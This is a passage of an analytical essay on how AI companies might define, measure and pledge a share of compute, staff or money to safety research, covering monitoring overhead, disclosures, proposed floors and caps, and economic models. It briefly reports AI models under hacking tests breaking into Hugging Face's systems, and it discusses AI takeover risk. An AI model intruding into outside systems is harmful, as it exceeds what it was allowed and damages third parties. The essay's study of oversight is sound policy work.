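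Westover and Sheffield set two conditions for a workable definition, besides resistance to relabelling. Restricting the activities the definition covers should slow AI progress substantially, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps.

They point out that the simplest way to meet all three conditions is to class everything an AI company does as capability work. They don't propose this because they want companies to be able to use the rest of their compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but would drop one or both exemptions if the boundaries proved too hard to judge.

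They would rather wrongly exclude safety work than wrongly admit capability work, which makes sense for a limit meant to slow AI down but has a drawback in a pledge to do safety research. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company that promised 7.5 million GPU-hours of safety research, does 5 million hours that are plainly about safety and another 5 million that are dual-use. If the dual-use work counts, Larkfield exceeds its pledge by 2.5 million hours. If it doesn't, Larkfield is 2.5 million hours short, and without the exemption for narrow safety work, none of its hours would count. Larkfield may find it easiest to make up the shortfall by replacing good dual-use projects with narrow ones that do less for safety.

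Even so, a strict rule is the safer starting point because of the temptation to relabel work. But it is not enough, because work that doesn't improve capabilities may have nothing to do with safety. For example, a redesign of an app's menus could pass as narrow product development. That is harmless under a limit on capability work, but it should not count towards a safety pledge. A pledge therefore also needs a list of what it includes, as OpenAI's had in 2023. A project would count only if it was on the list and did little for capabilities.

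Lifland suggests dividing compute into AI research, safety research and serving customers, with no separate category for dual-use work. A company could add that category and report the compute it covers without counting it towards the safety pledge. Readers could then see how much the safety share would rise if dual-use work counted, and an auditor would have fewer disputes to settle.

### OpenAI's monitoring and its 20 percent

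OpenAI expanded its monitoring in the summer of 2026, after models it was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code. The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It also covers every tool-enabled use of Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released. Simple detectors run all the time and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more compute. OpenAI estimated the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and said it varied substantially between workloads.

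The 20 percent is measured against the monitored inference alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it now monitors, so outsiders can calculate only a range for monitoring's share of the total. If monitored inference is a fraction *f* of the compute OpenAI uses for everything except monitoring, then monitoring takes 0.2*f* / (1 + 0.2*f*) of the total.

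| Monitored inference as a share of all other compute | Monitoring as a share of total compute |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 25 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 9.1 percent |
| 100 percent | 16.7 percent |

The last row is an upper limit that OpenAI can't have reached, because it uses some of its compute to adjust models during training, which isn't inference. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster", but even a cluster that ran only monitored inference would use just a sixth of its compute for monitoring, because the 20 percent is added to the compute used for inference. At OpenAI's rate, Larkfield's 4 million hours of safeguards would be enough to monitor 20 million hours of inference, so Larkfield could truthfully announce an overhead of 20 percent while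 its safeguards took 4 percent of its compute.

Even if the true share were known, it would not be the share that goes to safety research. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the cost "reflects internal research", in The Next Web's paraphrase, and that the company would not pass it on to customers. This most likely means that the monitors watch research rather than carry it out. OpenAI lists monitoring, alignment and security as separate safeguards.

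A company that pays for monitoring deserves some credit, but monitoring should be listed separately, as misuse classifiers are in Dean and Larsen's specimen, because the number of hours is a poor guide to the amount of protection. If OpenAI found a way to do the same monitoring with half the compute, a safety share that included it would fall. The hours would also fall whenever OpenAI ran fewer risky experiments, as it did during its two-week pause in reinforcement learning that summer.

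## Choosing the resource and the total

One research programme can use a large share of a company's staff and a small share of its chips. Larkfield, the invented company, might employ 200 researchers, 30 of whom work on safety and use 3 million of its 50 million research GPU-hours. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year and a GPU-hour costs $2, Larkfield spends $200 million on research, including $21 million on safety. Its safety share is then 15 percent of research staff, 10.5 percent of research spending or 6 percent of research compute. All three figures are correct, but Larkfield would presumably publicise the highest.

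### What compute, staff and money measure

Compute is the easiest of the three to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". The log that Dean and Larsen propose would record each research job's owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets. Outsiders also hold some of the evidence. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so they should know how many chips each developer rents, though not necessarily what the developer does with them.

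Compute is a flawed measure of safety work because some good safety research uses hardly any. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need very little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for a limit on capability work. Under a safety pledge in GPU-hours, the same rule would give no credit for mathematical research done on a whiteboard, and a company would have a reason to prefer compute-intensive projects to more informative ones.

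A headcount would include the mathematician, but it depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. The Superalignment team had about 25 members at the end, but Leike estimated that at least four times as many people were aligning OpenAI's current models. Both counts are more than two years old, and neither comes with a matching count of OpenAI's researchers, so they can't be used to calculate a staff share. Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure doesn't give a staff share either, since its three measurements cover AI's part in research, the oversight of AI agents, and compute.

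Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the work. By August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. A safety team of ten with thousands of AI agents may do more than a team of fifty without them, and the difference would appear in the company's compute records but not on its payroll.

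Research needs both inputs, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out: researchers without chips can't test their ideas, and chips without researchers have nothing worth running. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes the work of AI as well as people. If a company doubles the compute and leaves labour unchanged, progress speeds up by only 37 percent. Doubling labour alone adds 46 percent, and doubling both doubles the rate. The model describes software progress in general, so the weights for safety research could be quite different. But if it is even roughly right, a company could double its safety compute, as promised, and get much less than double the research because it hired nobody to use the chips.

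Estimates differ on how much each input contributes. According to Tadepalli, the evaluator METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the growth in research compute. A pledge that covered only one input would rely on one side of this dispute being right.

Money is the only measure that can combine people and chips in one total, so it best summarises what a company gives up, but what it buys depends on prices. An H100 on a one-year rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a fixed sum bought perhaps a third more computing. A company could also raise its safety spending by paying the same researchers more. Comparing companies is harder still. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent about 42 percent as much on cloud computing as OpenAI did, yet an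 OpenAI memo to investors estimated that Anthropic ended the year with about three-quarters of OpenAI's data centre capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year and that its chips may be cheaper. Either way, two companies could spend the same amount on safety compute and get very different amounts of it.

All of these records belong mainly to the companies, and giving an outsider access doesn't necessarily make them public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The same objection might apply to a detailed breakdown of research compute or staff, since rivals would learn which research a company was prioritizing. A single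 percentage reveals much less, so companies are probably more willing to publish one.

### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic published its compute figures on September 17, 2026. They cover the week of July 13 to 20, when safety research took about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development.

Anthropic defined safety work narrowly. It left out research that improved both safety and capability, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. IT之家 reports that the company therefore considers the 6 percent conservative. The total is also narrow, because it excludes the compute that serves customers.

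The disclosure also reports that safety's share of compute for the same week rises to about 12 percent if only the research and development carried out by AI itself is counted. This is probably because the largest training runs, which are mostly about capability, make up less of this smaller total. Anyone who quotes Anthropic's safety share therefore has to say which total it refers to.

Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, and that the percentage therefore doesn't directly represent its overall effort on safety. Much safety work does need less. A study of a small model's internals might take a few chips for a few days, while training a leading model takes a vast number for months. A company that cared equally about both would still give more of its chips to training.

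It is not true of the automated alignment research for which Leike wanted OpenAI's 20 percent. So whether 6 percent is low depends on whether Anthropic's safety researchers had all the chips they could use well. A company could help answer this by publishing how much compute its safety teams asked for and how much they got. At OpenAI, the clearest sign of trouble was that the leadership refused the Superalignment team's requests, which a percentage alone would not have revealed.

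One week of data gives a rough idea of scale. Unless that week was very unusual, Anthropic was not giving a fifth or a quarter of its research compute to what it defined as safety research. The data can also serve as a baseline for later comparisons if Anthropic keeps the same definition.

A single week's figure can't show a trend, or even a typical level, because research compute rises and falls with large training runs. Larkfield might use a million hours of research compute in a week when it is training a new model, with 60,000 of them, or 6 percent, going to safety. If the run then ends and research falls to 400,000 hours a week, the same 60,000 hours become 15 percent, although the safety team's work hasn't changed. OpenAI's pause in frontier training in August 2026 could have raised its safety share in this way. A company that could choose which week to report could pick one between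 training runs, so a pledge should use an average over a year or more.

Anthropic expects its numbers to change if the industry agrees to slow down. According to IT之家, the company describes the measurements as prototypes and says that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent verification. Ranking Anthropic against another company by this figure would be a mistake for now.

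Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20 percent, which was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured (though OpenAI left the size of that total unclear). If research takes half of Anthropic's compute, 6 percent of research compute is 3 percent of the total, and that is the figure to compare with OpenAI's 20 percent and with the AI Futures Project's proposed minimum of 25 percent of all compute.

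### One ledger, several percentages

The specimen disclosure by Dean and Larsen shows how much the choice of total matters. They invented the numbers to show what a company might publish under their auditing scheme. Their company divides its compute as follows:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 percent |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2 percent |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 percent |
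| Capability research and development | 64 percent |
| Other research and development | 4 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent |

Dean and Larsen define the 2 percent as a subset of customer use, but the column adds up to 100 only if the 2 percent is counted separately from the 19 percent for customer use. They also seem to count it as capability work, because the caption to their chart puts capabilities at 66 percent, the sum of the 64 and the 2. The 4 percent for other research is only a stand-in for safety research, because Dean and Larsen put dual-use work in the 64 percent.

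In a second version, Dean and Larsen show the same company after it has moved compute away from capability research. Customers now get 51 percent, classifiers 11, capability research 19 and other research 11, with 7 percent idle. The missing 1 percent is presumably customer use that feeds back into training, since they give capabilities a total of 20. The safety share can be any of these:

| What counts as safety | Total | Before | After |
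|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Other research | All compute except idle chips | 4.3 percent | 11.8 percent |
| Other research | All research | 5.9 percent | 36.7 percent |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8 percent | 22 percent |
| Other research and classifiers | All research and classifiers | 11.1 percent | 53.7 percent |

The highest figure is almost three times the lowest before the change and almost five times the lowest afterwards. After the change, a company could announce that it spends more than half of its "research and safeguards" compute on safety, and a critic could reply that the true share was 11 percent. The 5.9 percent in the table is based on numbers that Dean and Larsen made up, so its closeness to Anthropic's 6 percent doesn't corroborate Anthropic's figure.

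The third row rises so steeply because the company has both nearly tripled its other research and cut its capability research by 70 percent. If it had made only the cut, leaving other research at 4 percent of all compute, other research would still have risen from 5.9 to 17.4 percent of all research. People who want AI development to slow down may be happy to reward that cut. But it is a loophole in a pledge meant to produce more safety research, because a company could meet its target without doing any more of it.

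A total that includes all compute closes this loophole and is also easier to audit. An auditor has to identify only the safety work, because all other compute counts toward the total regardless of its purpose. If the total covers only research, someone must also separate research from customer service, and some compute, such as the 2 percent in the specimen, belongs to both.

The drawback is that the safety share then depends on sales. If Larkfield doubled the compute that serves its customers from 40 to 80 million hours, its 3 million hours of safety research would fall from 3 percent of all compute to about 2.1 percent, even though its research had not changed. Whether that is unfair depends on the pledge's purpose. More customers mean more people whom a faulty model could harm, which is a reason for more safety work, but much of that work would be monitoring, not research.

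All compute seems the better total for a single company's pledge, because it leaves less to argue about. Research compute is better for comparing a company that sells a lot with one that sells little. If a company published the hours in each category, readers could calculate both shares.

### Whose compute belongs in the total

A total of "all compute" still requires a rule for which chips count. Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding the chips that run these services may change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent. In Dean and Larsen's first ledger, adding another 25 units of compute for serving customers would reduce the safety share from 4 percent to 3.2 percent.

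Epoch AI's discussion suggests counting the compute over which a developer has operational control. If a company can't move a chip from customers to research, it can't move it to safety research either, so there is little point in including that chip in the total. This test is better than counting whatever compute the developer pays for, which would treat Anthropic and OpenAI differently. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on other companies' clouds, which made up roughly a tenth of its compute in 2025, while OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent chips at Microsoft.

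The total is also hard to define when a developer is part of a larger company. Google DeepMind gets its chips from Google, which also uses AI to choose advertisements and rents computing to other firms, including Anthropic. Epoch AI tries to leave out the core business and the rentals, but it is unsure how much of DeepMind's research supports Google's ordinary products. A pledge of 10 percent of Google's compute could require a very different amount of research from a pledge of 10 percent of Google DeepMind's. If the pledge covers only DeepMind, Google might also be able to shrink the total by moving a project to another division.

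### Spending in company filings

Investors can sue over false statements in stock-market filings, which might make these filings a good source for a safety share based on money. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company submits before it sells shares to the public. The filing describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI.

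Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten main points from the filing. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of that. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of the year, and it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. None of the ten points is an amount spent on safety, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for it. Even 1% of those compute commitments, if set aside for safety, would be about $8 billion.

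US accounting rules require a company to report its total expense for research and development, but not to divide it by purpose, so a company can comply fully without revealing what it spends on safety. If a company wants outsiders to be able to check a pledge of money, it also has to promise to publish the breakdown.

Epoch AI relies on reported figures of $6.8 billion for OpenAI's cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Nvidia told its investors that "one AI research and deployment company", which Epoch AI thinks is very likely OpenAI, had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting Nvidia chips from cloud providers. Such figures can help outsiders estimate the total, but they don't show how much of it went to safety.

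### A smaller share of a larger total

A falling safety share doesn't mean that a company is doing less safety work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 384,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. OpenAI's safety share in those years is unknown. If it had halved, from an invented 6 percent to 3, the result would have been:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
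|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power at year's end, in H100 equivalents | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 4.5 times |
| Safety's part, at 6 and then 3 percent | 23,000 | 52,000 | 2.3 times |
| Total cloud spending in the year | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4 times |
| Safety's part, at 6 and then 3 percent | $408 million | $489 million | 1.2 times |

A company could truthfully describe the same change as a halving of its safety share, a 20 percent increase in its safety spending or a doubling of its safety computing. The last two differ partly because one measures spending over a year and the other measures capacity at the end of it, and partly because newer chips do more for the same money. The estimates of computing power are also uncertain. When Epoch AI estimates it from spending instead of electricity, total computing power grows only 3.2 times, from 506,000 to 1.64 million. Safety computing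 would still have grown by about 60 percent.

Anthropic has grown so fast that its present small share for safety would once have been a very large amount. If half of the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 went on research, and if the July week was typical, safety research used about $300 million of compute in those three months. Anthropic could not have matched that rate in 2023 even if it had given all of its compute to safety.

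Whether the absolute amount of safety research or its share matters more depends on how the need for it grows. If making advanced AI safe takes a roughly fixed amount of research, the absolute amount matters and a falling share is not a problem. If each advance in capability creates new dangers to study, safety research has to keep pace with capability research, and a company that doubles its safety research while quadrupling its capability research is falling behind. The second view seems more plausible, since methods that work on one generation of models may fail on the next, but nobody has measured how quickly the need for safety research grows.

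A pledge can protect against both possibilities by setting two minimums. Larkfield could promise at least 15 percent of its research compute for safety research each year, and never fewer compute hours than the year before. The percentage would make safety research grow with the company. If Larkfield cut its other research, the percentage alone would let it cut safety research by the same proportion, and the rule about hours would prevent that.

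## The shares that have been proposed, and the reasons given

A company that has decided what to count and which total to measure it against still has to pick a number. Researchers and forecasters have proposed several since 2023, but they are percentages of different things.

### One third of research budgets

The one-third figure comes from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funding bodies to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on "ensuring safety and ethical use". The revised version published in *Science* in 2024 kept that figure.

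The share is of money spent on research and development only, so the cost of serving customers doesn't count. Larkfield, the invented company that spends $200 million on research and $21 million of it on safety, would have to raise its safety spending to about $67 million.

The purpose of the one-third share is broad. "Ethical use" could cover work against discrimination and misinformation, and Bengio and colleagues list social injustice and mass manipulation among the risks, alongside the loss of human control over AI. A company could therefore reach the share partly with work unrelated to controlling advanced systems, so the proposal requires less than a third to go to research on control. This breadth is consistent with their argument, since they say that present and future harms often share causes and remedies.

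They also describe the third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but if Larkfield gave a third of its research budget to safety and the rest to capability, safety would get only half as much as capability. Equal funding would take half the budget, unless another third went to research that was neither. Perhaps "comparable" only means "of the same order of magnitude". Anyone who borrows the wording for a pledge should specify either a third or equal funding, because at Larkfield the two differ by $33 million.

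The case for spending more on safety is stronger than the case for spending one third. Bengio and colleagues argue that humanity puts vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe. In the Science version they estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. They list unsolved problems, such as supervising models that can exploit weaknesses in their supervision, and argue that more capable models won't solve all of them by default. However, they don't estimate what solving these problems would cost, and the reason they give for one third is "given the stakes". The publication figure can't justify that share either, because it counts papers instead of money and leaves out research that companies don't publish.

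The same paper treats money as insufficient and also calls on governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and to pause it if necessary. Until such rules exist, it calls on companies to promise specific safety measures they will take if a model shows specific dangerous abilities.

### Floors under safety and caps on capability research

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that leading AI companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for "transparent" safety research. The group gives both numbers as examples, marked "e.g.", and says it spent "the better part of a week" on the whole set of proposals. The customer minimum is meant to let companies keep earning money while they do less capability research. The group included a safety minimum because some safety work needs a lot of compute,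 either for experiments in advance or for monitoring models as they run.

"Transparent" means that a company would publish the code and results of this research, with limited exceptions. It could also donate the compute to outside nonprofits. This is meant to avoid arguments about what counts as safety, because a company that used the transparent compute for capability research would pay the full cost and give its rivals the benefits. The AI Futures Project admits that companies might keep their newest code out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the research less relevant to the models that matter most.

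The two floors add up to 95 percent, so they cap everything else, including capability research, at 5 percent. To estimate the effect, the group assumed that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. In Dean and Larsen's example company, idle chips alone take 7 percent of compute, so that company could not meet both floors even if it did no capability research. The rule would have to exclude idle chips from the total or set lower floors.

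Dean and Larsen, writing for the same group three months later, proposed capping capability research directly. They estimated the effect of a cap of 15 percent of compute, but used 20 percent in their illustration.

A floor and a cap can have very different results, even when the numbers look equally strict. Suppose that Larkfield uses 47 million of its 100 million GPU-hours for capability research, 3 million for safety research and 40 million for customers, with safeguards and idle chips taking the other 10 million throughout. It could comply with either rule in at least two ways:

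| Rule and source of the compute | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 47 | 3 | 40 |
| Safety floor of 25 percent, taken from customers | 47 | 25 | 18 |
| Safety floor of 25 percent, taken from capability research | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Capability cap of 15 percent, freed compute to customers | 15 | 3 | 72 |
| Capability cap of 15 percent, freed compute to safety | 15 | 35 | 40 |

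The floor guarantees the safety research but not a slowdown, and the cap does the reverse. Larkfield would probably prefer the fourth row to the second, because it would sell more instead of less. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, customers also get most of the compute taken from capability research. Gan has modelled whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research.

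Companies could also cheat on the two rules in different ways. Under a floor, a company gains by labelling capability research as safety research. Under a cap, it can also gain by disguising capability research as work for customers. For example, it could sell model access to an outside firm that generates training data and sells the data back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on their customers' data.

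Because a cap is a share of a growing total, its effect shrinks over time. A company that cut capability research from 66 percent of its compute to 15 percent would at first leave that research with less than a quarter of the compute it had before. But if the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, capability research would have as much compute as before the cut after about 13 months. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress they expect once AI does AI research, by about a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

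The AI Futures Project gives another argument against any constant percentage. Most of the time gained would come while models were still relatively weak, but extra time is worth most later, when the risks are greater and AI can help with safety research. This is a good reason to make the share rise as models improve.

### 25 percent at 205 points

In November 2026 the forum user ptd proposed such a rising share. AI companies would commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. If companies won't commit voluntarily, ptd says governments should press them to. ptd doesn't think 25 percent is enough, but argues that companies might accept a moderate, concrete demand with a clear trigger, and that it would set a precedent for stricter ones.

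The 25 percent is the midpoint of the 20 to 30 percent of capital costs that, according to ptd, nuclear plants spend on safety. The score of 205 is an attempt to estimate when AI could do as much damage as the worst nuclear accident. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion. For the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which ptd calls "arguably" the worst AI attack so far, the figure is $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169.

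To get from damage to points, ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. This is borrowed from METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, which used to double with every 5 points. Taking the middle of the range for Binance, $4.5 billion, the trigger works out as:

169 + 5 × log₂(700 / 4.5) ≈ 205

Chernobyl cost about 156 times as much as the hack, which is a little over seven doublings, or 36 points. Using $6 billion instead gives 203, and using $3 billion gives 208.

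So the trigger hardly depends on which end of ptd's damage range is right, but heavily on the assumption about doubling. The trigger would be 191 if danger doubled every 3 points, and 242 if danger doubled every 10. A longer time horizon isn't the same as more damage, and ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate.

The trigger also depends on the starting point. ptd counts the whole loss from the Binance hack as damage done by AI, but if AI caused only $1 billion of it, the same formula puts the trigger at 216. That would be too late even by ptd's standards, since the post cites an estimate that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual work at a score of about 210. Even a trigger of 205 is only one of ptd's doublings before that point. The best public model scored 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the commitment would not yet apply to anyone.

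The nuclear figure needs checking before anyone relies on it. ptd links to a record in the US energy department's research archive and to a summary of reactor vendors' answers, compiled for a European partnership on small modular reactors. Vendors' answers about small reactors are weak evidence for a claim about nuclear plants in general. If 20 to 30 percent is the lower bound, as ptd says, the midpoint probably underestimates what nuclear plants spend.

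Even if the figure is right, the analogy is poor. A nuclear plant's capital cost covers things like emergency cooling and thick concrete, which protect people from that particular plant. The closest equivalent at an AI company is safeguard overhead, such as OpenAI's monitoring, not research into unsolved problems. OpenAI's overhead is about 20 percent on the inference it monitors, so by that comparison it might already be close to the nuclear level, which surely isn't the point ptd wants to make.

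The nuclear share is also a result rather than a target. Engineers build what the safety rules require, and the share is whatever fraction of the cost that turns out to be. Nobody would object if a cheaper, equally safe design lowered the percentage.

The timing also weakens the analogy. A nuclear plant's owners pay for its safety equipment before the reactor starts, but under ptd's trigger, AI companies would wait to spend the nuclear share until their models could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The comparison, if it is valid at all, supports spending the money earlier.

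### What governments have taken up

None of these proposals had become law by December 2026. The year's most prominent agreement between AI companies and a government was about audits. President Trump published it on September 29, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

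According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and form board committees to review the auditors' reports. The steps are voluntary, though the accord leaves open the possibility of making them law. The reported steps don't include a fixed share of compute, staff or money, but a company that committed to one could ask the same auditor to check it.

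Some policy proposals avoid fixed numbers on purpose. IFP would have the government identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move resources out of that research and into uses such as serving customers. This resembles ptd's trigger, but it depends on a particular danger instead of a general score. However, it leaves open how much a company would have to move, which is the main thing a fixed share specifies.

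### Arbitrary numbers and a small field

All these shares can be criticized as arbitrary. Bengio and colleagues did not derive their one-third share from a research budget, the AI Futures Project offered 25 percent as an example, and ptd based the same figure on reactors. The match between the last two is not evidence that 25 percent is the right share.

One reply is that a rule needs some number, and a rough one can be better than none. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) makes the related point that, unless people work out the mechanisms for slowing AI down in general now, policymakers will turn to a flawed version later. Another reply is that current shares are far below all the proposals, so one can think they should rise without knowing whether the right share is 20 percent or 33. Safety research, narrowly defined, took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in July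 2026.

That second reply is weaker than it sounds, because a low share is a problem only if more chips would produce more useful research. It also gives no basis for choosing between 10 percent and 25 percent. The complaint is a much weaker objection to the AI Futures Project's suggestion of a floor that starts at 5 percent and rises if the results are good, because the starting number matters less than the procedure for changing it.

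A more practical objection is that the field is too small to use so much money or compute well. Going from 6 percent to a third would give Anthropic's safety researchers about five and a half times their current compute. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, which may not fit safety research, that increase with the same labour would make progress only a little over twice as fast. Much of the extra compute would be wasted unless the company also found people, or AI systems, to use it.

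Several measures could widen the field. The AI Futures Project would let companies give compute to outside nonprofits, some of which presumably have ideas they lack the compute to test. In the Science version, Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments could supplement ordinary grants with prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet. These would bring in researchers who don't now work on safety, though not immediately.

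OpenAI's Superalignment team is also partial evidence against the objection, since it was short of chips, not people. But one small team's unmet requests don't show that a whole industry could make good use of a quarter of its compute.

Even if a company phased in its safety share, its safety compute could grow faster than any research field could hire. Suppose the company raised the share from 5 to 25 percent over five years, while its total compute grew fourfold every year. The share would grow by about 38 percent a year, so safety compute would have to multiply by about five and a half each year. AI systems would have to do most of the additional work, as Leike expected when he asked for OpenAI's 20 percent.

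## What economic models say about the right share

Economists usually divide a budget by a marginal rule, moving resources into safety until the last unit does as much good there as it would elsewhere. Gordon and Loeb applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity spending. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, has another million GPU-hours to allocate. If those hours would do more good in safety research than in capability research, they should go to safety. As the safety researchers use up their best ideas, each further million hours does less good, and Larkfield should stop adding to safety when another million would do equal good in either use.

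High stakes alone don't justify a large share, because the rule concerns only the last unit. Safety research could be the most valuable thing Larkfield does and still warrant few chips, if those few provide nearly all the benefit that chips can bring to it.

### When a constant share is best

The marginal rule leads to a constant share under one simple assumption. Let *x* be the share of compute for capability research and *s* the share for safety, with *x* + *s* = 1, and let the value of the result be

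*x*^*a* × *s*^*b*

The exponents measure how strongly value responds to each input. One percent more safety compute raises value by about *b* percent, however much there is already. A little more capability research then adds value in proportion to *a*/*x*, and a little more safety research in proportion to *b*/*s*. At the best division these are equal, so *s*/*x* = *b*/*a*, and therefore

*s* = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

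The best share is one third if *b* is half of *a*, and a quarter if *b* is a third of *a*. A company that gives safety 6 percent is acting as if *b* were about a sixteenth of *a*.

The right share does not depend on the company's size. With total compute *R*, the value is *R*^(*a*+*b*) × *x*^*a* × *s*^*b*, and the first factor is the same however the compute is divided. This is the best theoretical case for a fixed percentage, since the same share stays right if the company grows a hundredfold.

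The formula also suggests that choosing a round number does little harm unless it is far from the ideal share. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, the ideal share is one third, but a share of 25 percent still achieves 97 percent of the maximum value and a share of 50 percent achieves 92 percent. A share of 6 percent achieves only 60 percent. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for AI, so nobody knows which shares are far from the ideal.

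### When the best share changes

The best share depends heavily on the assumed returns to safety research. Suppose safety is a problem of fixed size, and each further unit of research solves the same fraction of what remains. Value is then *X* × (1 − e^(−*S*)), where *X* and *S* are amounts of compute instead of shares. The best safety share is 44 percent with a total of 1 unit, 22 percent with 10 units, and less than 5 percent with 100 units. As its total compute grows, the company does more safety research, but keeping the share constant would waste more and more of that compute.

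The opposite can happen if more capable systems are harder to make safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use these two equations:

performance = *B* × (capability compute)^β

safety = *A* × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds against a disaster, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If a company multiplies all its compute by *c* and keeps its shares the same, its safety changes by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, sixteen times the compute doubles the odds against a disaster when θ is 0.5 but halves them when θ is 1.5. To prevent that decline, the company would have to increase safety compute faster than capability compute.

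The best share can also change with technology. If AI systems learned to do good safety research themselves, extra compute for that research might become much more useful. In the first formula, if *b* rose from a quarter of *a* to equal *a*, the best share would rise from 20 to 50 percent.

### Gan's model of a developer's compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, November 2026) models customers, deadlines and a danger that builds up over time, none of which can be represented by two exponents. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

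The imaginary developer divides its compute among capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers. At what Gan calls full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Safety therefore gets about 9 percent of research compute, a somewhat larger share than Anthropic gave it in its July week. Total compute, *K*, doubles every six months.

Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, at a rate of

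φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^0.5

The term φ(*F*) grows tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. Because of the square root, halving the research share extends the period only from 18 months at full speed to about 22 months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which grows each month by

0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s* / 0.05)]

Half of the learning at the 5 percent share would happen without dedicated compute, for example from studying models in use. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

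The hazard is the monthly rate at which people might lose control of AI for good:

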